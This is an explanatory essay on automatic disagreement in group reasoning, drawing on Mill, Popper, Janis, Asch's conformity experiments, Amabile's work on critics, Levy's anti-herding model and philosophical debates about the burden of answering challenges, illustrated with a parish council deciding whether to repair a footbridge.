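# Automatic disagreement in groups: when challenging every statement makes shared reasoning worse

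## What is automatic disagreement, and why do groups want challenge at all?

Automatic disagreement, or reflexive contrarianism, is the habit of objecting to a statement because somebody made it, without any specific reason to doubt it. It occurs wherever people reason together, including on committees, in research seminars and in online forums. It is harder to judge than plain rudeness because groups need challenge (any request that a speaker defend, clarify or withdraw a statement), and a habitual objector supplies a lot of it. Philosophers have long argued that people hold their beliefs better when they have to defend them, and social psychologists have measured how one dissenter affects a group.

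Automatic disagreement is defined as a policy, so a single remark can't show whether someone is following it. Suppose a parish council is deciding whether to repair or replace an old footbridge. The engineer says the bridge has ten good years left, and a councillor replies that nobody can know that. Whether the reply is automatic depends on what the councillor would have said if the engineer had given the bridge two years. If the councillor would have given the same reply, the estimate played no part in producing the objection.

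An automatic objection may still be correct, and the bridge may well fail in year three. The objector may also be sincere, since people who object by habit can usually find a reason once they start talking. The habit comes in degrees, and someone might object to nearly everything the engineer says but almost nothing the treasurer says.

Automatic disagreement can look like dissent or a minority opinion. Dissent is holding and voicing a view that differs from that of others in the group. A councillor who reads the inspection report, thinks the piers are rotting and says so is dissenting. The same councillor would have kept quiet if the report had found no problems. A minority opinion is a view held by less than half the group. If eight councillors want repair and one privately wants replacement, that one has a minority opinion even if she never mentions it. An automatic objector may have no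 minority opinion, and may argue with the other eight for an hour and then vote with them.

A general sceptic wants strong evidence for every claim, including his own. A sceptical councillor asks what evidence supports the ten-year figure, accepts a good answer, and is just as doubtful about his own guess at the cost of timber. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's favoured view, whatever they believe. If the chair asks someone to make the case for replacement before the vote, everyone knows why that person is arguing, and the role ends when the council finishes that agenda item. The troll who proposes dynamiting the bridge wants to see the treasurer lose his temper, and would stop if nobody reacted.

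People blur these labels, often to their own advantage. An article on the website Big Think cites the writer Juliana Britto Schwartz, who complains about self-appointed devil's advocates in political arguments. Schwartz thinks most of them believe what they are saying but pretend to be playing a role because their view is unpopular. If so, they are authentic dissenters (people who believe the position they argue for) posing as devil's advocates.

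Psychologists also call deliberately going against a group's position anticonformity. They class it as a dependent behaviour because the anticonformist has to know what the group thinks before deciding what to say. Automatic disagreement is dependent in the same way, but one person's passing remark can prompt it even when the group has no position.

### Mill and Popper

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for welcoming opposition in *On Liberty* (1859), where he gave four grounds for hearing people who contest a received opinion. The first is that their opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it because they feel certain is claiming to be infallible. The second is that their opinion may be false but still contain some truth that the common view lacks. Mill thought it most common for conflicting opinions to each hold part of the truth. He gave the example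 of Rousseau's attack on eighteenth-century civilisation, which he judged to be further from the truth than the opinions it opposed, but still valuable for the truths they had left out.

The other two grounds apply even when the accepted opinion is entirely true. People who never have to defend a belief come to hold it as a prejudice, with little idea of the reasons for it. Eventually they forget what it means and just repeat the words. Mill calls such a belief "a dead dogma, not a living truth". These two grounds give the habitual objector the most support, because they don't require the objection to be right. Mill even says that when an important truth has no opponents, people should invent some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise.

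But Mill was arguing against silencing objectors, not that everyone should object. His chapter includes several limits that enthusiasts tend to skip. In mathematics, he says, all the argument is on one side, so a student loses nothing by never hearing a theorem denied. He expects the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as people learn more, and he counts that as progress, though with a drawback. He defends criticism that finds weaknesses without offering an alternative as a means to knowledge, but concedes that it would be a poor final result. He also wants objections to come from people who believe them and defend them in earnest. He thinks free discussion mainly benefits calmer bystanders, while the people arguing gain little and often become worse partisans.

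Mill held that criticism protects and enlivens knowledge. Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, went further and argued that knowledge grows through criticism. He started from the logical point that observations can refute a general theory but can never establish one. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan contradicts it. Popper concluded that scientists should propose bold conjectures and then try hard to refute them. He described this process as a cycle that moves from a problem to a tentative theory, then to the elimination of errors, and then to a new problem revealed by the theories that survive. On Popper's account, a theory that has passed severe tests can be accepted provisionally, but it has not become certain or even probable.

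Popper held that any statement is open to criticism, but merely objecting to a statement doesn't test it. A test in his sense needs a possible observation that the theory rules out. Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted that starlight passing the sun would bend by a particular amount, so the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 could have found it wrong. The councillor who says "nobody can know that" has named no observation that would count against the engineer's ten years, and so hasn't tested the claim. Popper also thought that people discussing a problem have to take a lot of background knowledge for granted for the time being. They may question any piece of it, but not all of it at once. He even allowed scientists a little dogmatism, because those who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science,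 thought Popper should have allowed much more, since scientists mostly get their detailed work done by leaving their basic framework alone.

### Groupthink

While Mill and Popper describe the benefits of challenge, the psychologist Irving Janis tried to describe what happens to a group that lacks it. He used the term "groupthink" for a strong tendency to seek agreement that suppresses critical inquiry and leads to bad decisions, and he thought highly cohesive groups were especially prone to it. According to the magazine The Psychologist, Janis chose the word to echo Orwell's "doublethink" and drew his examples from American disasters: the lack of readiness at Pearl Harbor, the escalations in Korea and Vietnam, and the failed landing of anti-Castro rebels at the Bay of Pigs.

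The last is the standard illustration. According to Janis in *Group think*, President Kennedy's advisers uncritically accepted the Central Intelligence Agency's plan on the false assumption that the United States could keep its part in the landing secret. Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, collectively explain away warnings, and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They also censor their own doubts, mistake the resulting silence for unanimity, and pressure anyone who speaks up, while a few act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information out. In his model, the causes included cohesion, but also insulation from outsiders, a directive leader, members of similar background, and stress.

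Janis's theory of groupthink has held up less well than its fame suggests. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) judged the empirical evidence to be "at best, mixed", with case studies sometimes offering some support. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, was more favourable, but he mainly praised the theory's usefulness in prompting research, and he called the body of empirical work small, though growing. Someone who studies only decisions that went badly will also find suppressed doubts in many of them, but won't learn how often equally cosy groups decided well. Janis's symptoms are a reasonable list of things to watch for, but they are weak evidence that more objections would have led to better decisions.

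A narrower finding, group polarisation, gives a better reason to worry about agreeable groups. When people who already lean one way discuss a question, they usually end up leaning further. The Big Think article describes an experiment that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran with two colleagues in Colorado. They had small groups of left-leaning people in Boulder and right-leaning people in Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After the discussions, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also grew more alike, even when members gave them anonymously. Sunstein attributes this partly to people having their first view reinforced and partly to their wish to look good to the others. He suggests a devil's advocate as one remedy, but warns that listeners may ignore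 an objector they know is acting.

### Asch's lines

The most direct evidence on what a dissenter does comes from experiments by the social psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how he seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and showed them two cards, one with a single vertical line and one with three. Each student in turn called out which of the three matched the single line. The task was easy. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging alone were right more than 99 per cent of the time, according to the fuller account in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956).

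All but one of the students were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer, and the one real subject, sitting next to last, heard nearly all of them before he spoke. The 123 subjects went along with the majority's error in 36.8 per cent of their answers on those trials. Nobody argued with the subject; Asch had told his helpers not to, and not even to look directly at him.

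About a quarter of the subjects never gave in. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how psychologists present their classic studies, complains that textbooks make this a story about conformity when about 68 per cent of the critical answers were independent (63 per cent by Asch's own figure). The complaint is fair, since most people said what they saw most of the time. But people who could see the right answer still gave a wrong one about a third of the time, when the rest of the group had unanimously done so without arguing for it.

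Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated the basic result with 210 people at the University of Bern. They found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when they paid a franc for each correct answer. They also had the planted majority answer yes or no to general political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. Subjects were on average 38 percentage points more likely to say yes when the majority had said yes than when it had said no. Franzen and Mader did not test what happens when one member of the planted majority disagrees with the rest.

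Asch first varied the size of the majority and found that it mattered only up to a point. Subjects made errors 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Larger majorities, up to 15, made little further difference. Unanimity mattered far more. With one ally who answered truthfully, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. If the ally joined the majority after six trials, the errors returned almost in full. If he instead left the room, supposedly to meet the dean, some of his protective effect remained.

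A truthful ally might help by confirming what the subject sees, or by showing that a person can disagree. To separate these explanations, Asch planted a dissenter who was also wrong. In one version, the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one closer to the truth, and the majority's effect fell by about a third. In the other, the majority chose the moderately wrong line and the dissenter chose the worst one. Errors dropped to 9 per cent, about as low as with a truthful ally, even though the dissenter was further from the truth than the majority. The two versions also differ in how wrong the majority was, so the gap between them does not show that a more mistaken dissenter helps more.

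The effect can also carry over to a different group and a different question. In *Modelling courage*, Nemeth and Chiles (1988) had groups of four judge the colour of blue stimuli, and in some groups one member called them green. The same people later faced a majority that repeatedly called red slides orange. Those who had heard the mistaken dissenter conformed much less, even if he had wavered between blue and green. Those who had heard him say green every time were almost completely independent. Nemeth (2010) reviewed decades of such work in *Minority Influence Theory* and concluded that dissenters "liberate people to say what they believe" and stimulate original thinking even when they are wrong.

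In a study at the University of Pittsburgh, 103 women answered visual questions and questions of opinion under group pressure. A dissenter who gave the "right" answer reduced conformity on both, but an extreme dissenter reduced it only on the visual questions. Perhaps people who hear a wrong answer about a line are still reminded to trust their eyes, but have nothing comparable to rely on when they hear an outlandish opinion. This limit on the value of extreme dissent matters for most real meetings, because most of what committees argue about is closer to opinion than to the length of lines.

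Even so, a defender of constant objection can cite Asch's extreme dissenter as solid evidence. He was nearly an automatic objector, instructed to differ from both the majority and the subject. His answers were wrong on every trial that counted, yet he helped, which suggests that even a mistaken dissenter can free other people to say what they see. But he only called out a number when his turn came. He asked nobody to defend an answer, nobody had to reply to him, and he took up no more of the session than anyone else. He dissented without challenging anyone, unlike a member who contests each statement as it is made, so his example leaves open whether objecting to everything would also help.

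## Why do some people object to almost everything?

An objection takes only a few seconds to make and can make the person who raises it seem intelligent. The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested whether criticism has this effect in a 1983 paper called "Brilliant but Cruel".

Amabile took excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same reviewer, removed the name, and edited each into a favourable and an unfavourable version. The Dish (2014) quotes a column by the technology writer Clive Thompson, who reports that 55 students, about half of them women, judged the reviewer's intelligence from these excerpts. They thought the negative author was smarter "by a lot", as Amabile told Thompson, but also less warm and more cruel. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Bakadesuyo's blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, Amabile ran two studies and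 used both edited and unedited reviews. Readers rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert even when independent judges thought the positive review had better content and made its case more forcefully.

The students, however, were judging a stranger from a short extract, so they couldn't tell whether he panned every book. A habitual objector's colleagues eventually notice the pattern, so the reward is probably largest among people who haven't met him before. That may be one reason the habit does well online. Thompson became interested in the subject because his cranky tweets were retweeted much more than his cheerful ones, though people may have shared them only because they were amused.

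### Criticising to impress

Amabile's readers rewarded harshness, but that doesn't show that anyone is harsh to get the reward. An earlier paper by Amabile and Ann Glazebrook (1982) comes closer to showing this. In two experiments, people criticised others' work more when the researchers had made them feel insecure about their intellectual standing, or when they expected an audience of higher status than themselves. Gibson and Oberlander (2008) directly studied people who wanted to seem clever and found that they judged work more harshly, which the researchers called hypercriticism. A post on UBC Blogs about their work and Amabile's cynically concludes that anyone who wants influence on social media should concentrate on critical posts.

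The effort to impress may also change what the critic believes. *Trying to create an impression can alter your perception of others* (Jarrett, 2010) describes five experiments that Bryan Gibson and Elizabeth Poposki ran with hundreds of undergraduates. Each student watched a short film and then discussed it over a webcam, in two exchanges of 15 and 8 seconds, with someone secretly working for the researchers. The researchers told half the students to make a particular impression, such as seeming smart. Those students came away thinking that their partner had less of the quality they were trying to display. The finding is related to the hypercriticism study but doesn't replicate it, because the students rated a person rather than a piece of work. Still, it suggests that someone who objects to look clever may sincerely come to believe that the people around him are not very smart.

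Habitual critics are less likeable, but in some settings this does them little harm. Andrews (2018), in *When People Would Rather Work with Competent Jerks Than Likable Fools*, reports a study in which people choosing whom to work with gave less weight to warmth when their own money depended on the choice. Melwani and Barsade (2011) argue that showing contempt makes a person seem strong and superior to others.

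Harshness can also backfire. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, someone who had edited book reviews warns scholars that a savage review reflects badly on the reviewer. *Demeaning extrinsic motivation leads to increased perceptions of hypocrisy*, which covers ten studies with 3,153 people, provides experimental evidence of something similar. When people try to look principled by calling it shallow to be motivated by money, listeners tend to find them hypocritical. Perhaps audiences accept harshness about a book more readily than harshness about other people's motives, which looks more like self-promotion.

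People can also look clever without criticizing anything. *Appearing smart* (2007) examined how well people can make strangers and conversation partners think they are intelligent. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How to Look Smarter* (2015), people who were trying to look intelligent on video sat up straight, looked at others while listening or speaking, put on a serious face and avoided touching their hair. Only the posture and the eye contact raised observers' estimates of their IQ. People also impressed observers by seeming relaxed, speaking clearly in a pleasant voice and responding to what their partner was saying.

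Justin Berg, who studies creativity in organisations, calls the reward for harshness the "cruelty incentive" in his chapter of *Creativity at Work* (Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020), a collection in honour of Amabile. He points out that tearing down someone else's idea is much less work than having a good one. His own alternative is benevolence, by which he means looking for what is promising in an idea before rejecting it. He concedes that pessimists may seem more profound in the short run, but claims that benevolent people judge better.

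For his main evidence, Berg asked circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, then checked the predictions against the reactions of a large sample of audience members. People who created acts predicted the success of other creators' acts better than managers did, although they overrated their own. Managers did no better than members of the public. Creators also liked the acts more on average, and people who liked the acts more overall made more accurate predictions, especially about the most novel ones. In a follow-up experiment, Berg found signs that the creators' advantage came partly from the habit of generating ideas, so liking the acts more may not fully explain it. A circus act succeeds if the audience enjoys it, so it is less clear that an appreciative attitude would help with a question such as whether a bridge will last another ten years.

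### Contradicting the adviser

Amabile's readers may have been fooled, but the economist Gilat Levy showed that contradiction can also impress an audience that reasons perfectly well. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) models decision makers who care about their reputation for ability and receive information from other people. In her model, they contradict public information too often, including their advisers' recommendations, which Levy called "anti-herding".

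As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the chair of a parish council must decide whether to repair or replace a footbridge. A published inspection report gives a 70 per cent chance that repair is the right choice. Half of all chairs are experts who can tell which choice is right by looking at the bridge, and the other half are novices who know only what is in the report. Each chair knows which kind she is, but the voters don't, and they never find out whether she chose correctly.

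If every chair did what was best for the bridge, novices would always follow the report and choose repair, while experts would choose repair 70 per cent of the time and replacement 30 per cent. Voters who saw a chair choose replacement would be certain she was an expert, because novices would never go against the report. If they saw her choose repair, they would put the chance that she was an expert at only about 41 per cent.

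A novice who wants to be taken for an expert therefore has a reason to choose replacement. As more novices do this, contradicting the report becomes weaker evidence of expertise. Once novices choose replacement 30 per cent of the time, as often as experts do, it no longer helps their reputations, because voters can't tell from either choice who is an expert. But novices choose replacement at random, whereas experts choose it when the report is wrong. A novice who cares about little except her reputation therefore makes the right choice 58 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if she had followed the report.

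This is automatic disagreement, since the novice would have chosen repair just as often if the report had favoured replacement by the same margin.

The result depends on how much the voters eventually learn. If they always find out which choice was right, a novice who contradicts a correct report reveals that she is a novice. That risk stops novices from contradicting a report that is 70 per cent reliable, but if the report is only 60 per cent reliable, they contradict it a fifth of the time. Excessive contradiction is therefore most likely on questions where the public evidence is weak or nobody ever learns the answer, which include many of the questions committees argue about.

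Suppose the engineer who wrote the report has no career to worry about and only wants the right decision about the bridge. He believes repair has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If he writes that down, and the voters will never learn whether repair was right, a novice chair will overrule him 30 per cent of the time. If he writes 95 per cent and everyone believes him, she will overrule him only 5 per cent of the time and make the right choice 68 per cent of the time, so exaggerating improves the decision. But the chair and the voters can work this out too, and they will then discount what he writes. He will have no way to tell them when he really is 95 per cent sure.

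Levy's model has the same general result. Advisers who care only about the outcome still bias their recommendations, because they expect the decision maker to contradict them too often. She also found that some decision makers refuse to consult an adviser even when the advice is free. One plausible reason is that asking for help makes them look as though they need it. Levy reached these conclusions in an earlier version, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (2000), without assuming that the adviser and the decision maker were competing for pay or a future job.

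There is some evidence of anti-herding outside the models. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* used a survey of Israeli firms that controlled what they heard about the consensus forecast for inflation, and found a significant tendency to anti-herd. This doesn't establish the motive, since a firm might have other reasons to stand apart from the consensus.

Levy's theory explains why people object too often better than it explains why some object to almost everything. In the footbridge example, experts go against a report 30 per cent of the time, so a chair who went against every report would soon reveal that she was a novice. Someone who wants to look clever should object selectively. A person who objects to almost everything is either trying to look clever and doing it badly, facing a new audience each time, or objecting for some other reason.

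### When reputation makes people agree

Concern for reputation can just as easily produce conformity. In Scharfstein and Stein's "Herd Behavior and Investment" (1990), managers don't know whether they are able. Able managers tend to receive the same information, because it reflects the truth, while the others receive noise. A manager who copies an earlier investment seems able because she appears to have received the same information as the first manager. If the investment fails, the two share the blame, and observers may attribute the failure to bad luck.

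Prendergast's "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993) traces conformity to how firms evaluate workers. A firm often can't check directly whether a worker's findings are correct, so it compares them with what the manager believes. A worker who has some idea of the manager's opinion will then skew the findings towards it.

Whether people herd or anti-herd depends partly on whether they know how able they are. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, found that managers herd when they have no private knowledge of their own ability, and anti-herd when they have enough of it. In the footbridge example, the expert backs her own judgement because she knows it is good, so going against the report becomes a sign of expertise, which gives others a reason to imitate it.

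Existing reputation also affects how readily people disagree. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* models decision makers who follow the herd to protect their standing, and finds that those with a high reputation do it less because they trust their own information more and can survive a bad outcome. Herding becomes more likely when experts' information is highly correlated, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model. Rivalry can make a well-regarded expert even more likely to disagree. In *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023) modelled two experts whom an employer compares. When they start with equal reputations, both can report honestly. When one starts ahead, she may contradict her rival, and even her own information, to make the comparison harder and keep her lead.

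These models seem to predict that unsure people will go along with everyone else. Amabile and Glazebrook's insecure critics can still fit them, because suspecting that you lack ability is different from not knowing whether you have it. In the footbridge example, the novices know they are novices, and they do all the excessive contradicting. The high-status audience is easier to explain, because Prendergast's worker avoids contradicting the boss, whereas Amabile and Glazebrook's subjects were criticising a third person's work in front of someone they wanted to impress. The same employee could do both in one meeting, agreeing with the director and finding fault with everything a colleague suggests.

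### Innocent explanations

Some people who seem to object to everything may do so out of a habit learned in training, not to seek a reward. People earn credit in seminars, law courts and peer review for finding flaws in arguments, and a student who is praised for this for years may keep doing it at parish council meetings. The direct evidence for this is thin. Crooked Timber's *Philosophy and Smarts* (2016) discusses the complaint that philosophers overvalue brilliant figures who publish little, and finds it exaggerated but basically sound. It adds that English departments also treat certain styles of personality and self-presentation as marks of excellence. It shows that academic fields reward a personal manner, but that manner need not involve finding fault.

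Temperament probably plays a part too. Scientific American reports research by the psychologist Dustin Wood and colleagues, who asked volunteers to rate other people. Those who gave negative ratings were more likely to be disagreeable, antisocial and narcissistic, and their ratings of others had changed little a year later. The study measured opinions about people, and someone could think well of his colleagues and still doubt everything they say. But such stable differences would make some members of any group more critical than others, whatever the rewards.

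Other critics notice more mistakes. An accountant may spot five errors in a budget that nobody else at the table can see, and be right each time. People can also sincerely think they see more than others and be wrong. Wald and O'Brien (2020), in *Clueless Critics*, compared people who had watched an expert performance once with people who had watched it 20 times. Repeated watching made the task look easier and led people to criticise others' failed attempts more harshly. A councillor who has read about many successful bridge repairs might judge an engineer harshly for the same reason.

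The simplest explanation is that people tend to speak only when they have something to add. Suppose a member of an online forum reads a hundred posts, agrees with 95 of them and objects to the other five. Saying "I agree" 95 times would waste people's time, and many forums have a voting button for it, so she comments only on the five. All her comments are objections, although she agrees with nearly everything she reads. They look just like the comments of someone who read only five posts and objected to them all. When users argue about the motives of a persistent critic, as they have on the discussion site LessWrong, they can't settle the matter from the comments alone, because they would also need to know which posts the critic read without commenting on them.

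## What separates testing a claim from attacking it?

Suppose the parish council must choose between repairing its footbridge for £10,000 and replacing it for £60,000. The engineer recommends repair because he expects the repaired bridge to last ten years. One councillor answers, "You inspected it in February, when the river was high. Did you see the piers below the waterline? If they're sound down there, I'll vote for repair." Another answers, "Engineers always say that, and nobody can predict a river."

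Both councillors have challenged the engineer, and both may sincerely doubt him, but only the first has tested his estimate. The engineer can answer the first councillor by sending down a diver or admitting that he didn't look, and either way the council will know more about the bridge. The second councillor has attacked the estimate without giving him anything to check, so he can only repeat himself or defend engineers.

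Politeness has little to do with whether a challenge tests a claim. "Rubbish, you never looked under the water" tests the estimate even though it is rude, while the polite "With the greatest respect, can any of us really know?" does not test it.

The first councillor says which part of the estimate she doubts and why. The high river is a problem with this inspection in particular. The objection that "rivers do as they please" applies to any estimate for any bridge, including a new one, so it can't help the council choose between the two.

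Her question also matters for the decision. Ignoring interest, a new bridge that lasted 40 years would cost £1,500 a year. A repair that lasts ten years costs £1,000 a year, and it stays cheaper than replacement as long as it lasts more than six years and eight months. If a critic proves that the repair will last only nine years, the engineer was wrong, but the council should still vote for repair. It should vote against repair if rotten piers will bring the bridge down in five years. A load-bearing claim is one that would change the conclusion if it were false. Here that claim is that the repair will last at least seven years or so, although the engineer said ten.

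It can be hard to tell which claims an argument depends on. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce wanted philosophers to reason with many slender arguments, like the fibres of a cable, rather than with a chain that fails at its weakest link. If the engineer's whole case depends on the piers, a doubt about them is fatal. If he also has load tests and the records of similar bridges upstream, the doubt may only weaken his case. People who attack arguments tend to treat them all as chains, as if one doubtful statement refuted the whole argument. A defensive speaker can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a fatal objection as a detail.

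The first councillor has also said what would satisfy her. If the diver finds sound piers, she will have to vote for repair or explain why not. But not every critic should have to do this. A carpenter who has crossed the bridge daily for 30 years may feel that it has started to move oddly, without knowing what is wrong or what would reassure him. His unease is still some evidence of a problem, because he didn't feel it last year. Refusing to name a satisfactory answer becomes a bad sign when a critic has already rejected several reasonable ones.

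### Isolated demands for rigour

A critic can be specific, relevant and clear about what he wants, and still be unfair. Scott Alexander's blog post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) describes one way this happens. It imagines a government "Science Czar" judging research on the minimum wage. Economists bring him a study showing that it helps the economy, with a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in 20. The czar asks for one in 100. Five years later they have it, but he objects that the study is only correlational and asks for a randomised trial. Governments split their countries in half for ten years to run one, and the minimum wage does well again. Now the czar worries that other teams ran the same trial, got unremarkable results and never published them.

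Any good scientist might raise each of these objections. But when another team looks at six restaurants in Ohio and finds a slight, statistically insignificant trend against the minimum wage, the Czar declares the matter settled.

Alexander calls this an isolated demand for rigour. He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells the ranchers that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, so these can't be the cows they bought, but he expects the bank to recognise him when he withdraws his money. Alexander doesn't object when the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is that strict about everyone's statistics. He does object to the journalist Matt Yglesias's argument against humanitarian air strikes, which was that the money would do more good preventing malaria. He suspects that Yglesias would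 never hold public broadcasting to that standard. Alexander's test is whether the critic would apply the same argument to everything else.

Failing this test doesn't make an objection wrong. The Czar was right about correlational studies, and the economists should answer him even if he is a hypocrite, but also ask him to hold the restaurant study to the same standard. Using different standards is sometimes fair. A council can reasonably want stronger evidence for keeping an old bridge open than for closing it, because closing a safe bridge causes a detour, while keeping an unsafe one open could kill somebody.

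Alexander's test is hard to apply to habitual objectors. Someone who makes the same demand of every speaker isn't making an isolated demand, and may look as principled as Shalizi. He can usually be caught only by checking whether his own claims meet that demand. For example, "Nobody can know how long a bridge will last" is a sweeping statement about engineering, and a person who says it should be ready to explain how he knows.

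### Doubt without a reason

The hardest case is a bare "Why?" that gives no hint of what might be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker has to answer it, and part of the disagreement is about whether anyone can really doubt a claim without a reason.

Peirce argued that people come to doubt what they once believed because they have found a positive reason to. He was writing against Descartes, who taught that philosophy should begin by doubting everything. Peirce answered that nobody can do this, because people start with beliefs they have never thought to question, and adopting a rule of doubt won't remove them. He said that Descartes's followers give up their beliefs only in form, and aren't satisfied until they have formally recovered them all. He compared this to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole, and urged philosophers not to "pretend to doubt in philosophy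 what we do not doubt in our hearts".

A councillor who says nobody can trust the bridge and then walks home across it is probably pretending in this way. But Peirce was writing about how people should conduct their own inquiries, and in a group a challenge can be useful even if the person making it has no doubts. The first councillor might be sure that the piers are sound and still ask about them so that her colleagues can hear the answer. Her question is useful because the high river is a reason to doubt the piers, whether or not she doubts them herself.

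Peirce also wrote that when disciplined and candid people examine a theory carefully and refuse to accept it, its author ought to start doubting it too. Their refusal can be a reason for doubt, but only if it results from the examination and they wouldn't have rejected the theory whatever it said.

Ludwig Wittgenstein went further in *On Certainty* (1969), a collection of notes from the last year and a half of his life. He argued that a person who tried to doubt everything wouldn't get as far as doubting anything. A historian can check a story about Napoleon against letters and dispatches, but only if she takes for granted that the documents aren't all forgeries and that her eyes are working. Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to hinges, which have to stay put for a door to turn. In the same way, the councillor's question about the waterline makes sense only if she assumes that the engineer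 visited the right bridge and that the piers hold it up.

One of Wittgenstein's examples is close to automatic disagreement. A pupil interrupts so often with doubts about whether things exist or what words mean that his teacher can't explain anything. The teacher tells him to stop, since his doubts don't make sense yet. Wittgenstein thinks the teacher is right, and that the pupil hasn't learned how to ask questions.

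This doesn't tell a group which assumptions to leave alone. Wittgenstein knew that such assumptions change over time, and one of his own examples later proved false. He wrote that everyone believes it is impossible to get to the moon, but people first landed there in the year the book came out.

### The regress and the default

If a speaker has to answer every bare "Why?", it is hard to see where the answers could end. Bronner (2013), in *Assertions Only?*, illustrates the problem with a conversation between Abe and Bea. Abe thinks it will rain tomorrow, and Bea asks why she should think that's true. He replies that the weatherman said so, and she asks the same question about that. He says he saw it on television, and she asks again. Abe needs a new reason every time Bea repeats her question, and she can keep repeating it.

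The ancient sceptics turned this into an argument that nobody is justified in believing anything. Cìntora (2011), in *Brief commentary on Michael Williams’ Criticism of Agrippan Scepticism*, presents it as three bad options. Abe can go on giving reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at some statement and refuse to support it. If none of these justifies his forecast, he should give it up, along with everything else he believes.

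The philosopher Michael Williams thinks the trouble starts with the rules of the conversation. As Cìntora quotes him, he complains that the sceptic makes claimants always responsible for citing evidence and gives challengers "a standing licence" to request it. He would replace this with something like the presumption of innocence. People are entitled to what they believe and assert by default, and they have to defend it only if someone gives a positive reason to think it is false or that they reached it unreliably. Abe can then stop after citing the weatherman, unless Bea points out, say, that the forecast has been wrong all week.

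Robert Brandom gives a related account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). When a speaker asserts something, other people may repeat it on his authority, and in return he takes responsibility for showing that he was entitled to say it. He only has to show this if someone challenges him appropriately. Wanderer explains in *Brandom's Challenges* that the speaker can then support the claim with another claim, refer the challenger to the person he got it from, or challenge the challenge itself. Until one of these succeeds, the speaker loses the right to rely on what he said. Because a challenge has this effect, Wanderer insists that it can be improper and that the challenger can be asked to defend it.

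Wanderer uses "challenge" more narrowly than most people do, and separates it from a request for reasons. A request for reasons doesn't imply that anything is wrong with the claim, and the speaker may be able to ignore it. But ignoring a challenge counts as rejecting it, so staying silent is no better than answering badly. In a meeting, "Why ten years?" could be either. An engineer who takes it for curiosity and says "It's in the appendix" may seem evasive to people who heard a challenge. Critics could prevent this misunderstanding by saying which they mean.

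Cìntora rejects the default view, partly because he thinks an unsupported belief is still a dogma even if people call it an entitlement. Moving the burden of proof to the sceptic doesn't supply the missing evidence. He also worries about who decides which challenges are reasonable. A community of creationists could dismiss every objection to its core beliefs as absurd, and by its own standards its members would remain entitled to those beliefs. The problem is serious in ordinary groups too, because Janis's "mindguards" could use such a rule to reject challenges as inappropriate.

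Another of his arguments, which uses an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, is weaker. In the example, you take part in a drug trial where half the volunteers get a pill that inverts their colour vision and the other half get a placebo. A wall looks red to you. You have no more reason to think you got the drug than the placebo, but you can no longer conclude that the wall is red. Cìntora suggests that if evenly balanced evidence about your eyesight is enough to undermine the belief, having no evidence should be enough too. But as a volunteer, you know there is a one-in-two chance that the drug has inverted your colour vision. Williams could accept that as a good reason for doubt that people outside the trial don't have.

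### The case for answering everyone

Michael Rescorla, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, takes the opposite, broadly "egalitarian" view that every assertion needs a defence when someone challenges it. In *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009), he calls people like Williams and Brandom "dialectical foundationalists" because they hold that some assertions don't need a defence merely because someone challenges them.

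His case starts from the purpose of reasoned discussion, which is to assess claims rationally by exchanging arguments and counter-arguments. If Bea doesn't accept Abe's claim and he tells her it needs no support, he has stopped assessing it with her and started insisting on it, even though he may be right and she may be tiresome.

Egalitarians hold that any statement must be defended if challenged, which allows a regress in which each defense is challenged in turn. Rescorla (2009), in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, argues that this isn't worrying. A speaker only has to defend the statements a listener actually challenges, and most listeners stop after a while. If a listener never stops, the speaker will fail to convince them. Rescorla thinks this shows only that some people can't be reasoned with, and that good arguments were never guaranteed to persuade everyone.

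He also separates having a justified belief from justifying it to somebody else. He agrees with traditional foundationalists that some beliefs can be justified without resting on further beliefs, but he thinks a speaker who voices one still has to defend it if a listener objects. Abe might know that he saw the forecast because he remembers seeing it, even though he can't show Bea his memory. So he can lose the argument and still reasonably expect rain. The sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow, because the sceptic mistakes failing to persuade someone for failing to know.

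The most intuitive objection to Rescorla is that some challenges are silly. It seems bizarre to demand evidence from a man who says that he feels happy or that one minus one is zero. An egalitarian can agree that the demand is bizarre and still hold that the man must answer it if he wants to keep reasoning with the person who asked. Claims like these are also rare in meetings, where people mostly dispute things like costs and dates, for which they can usually give some support.

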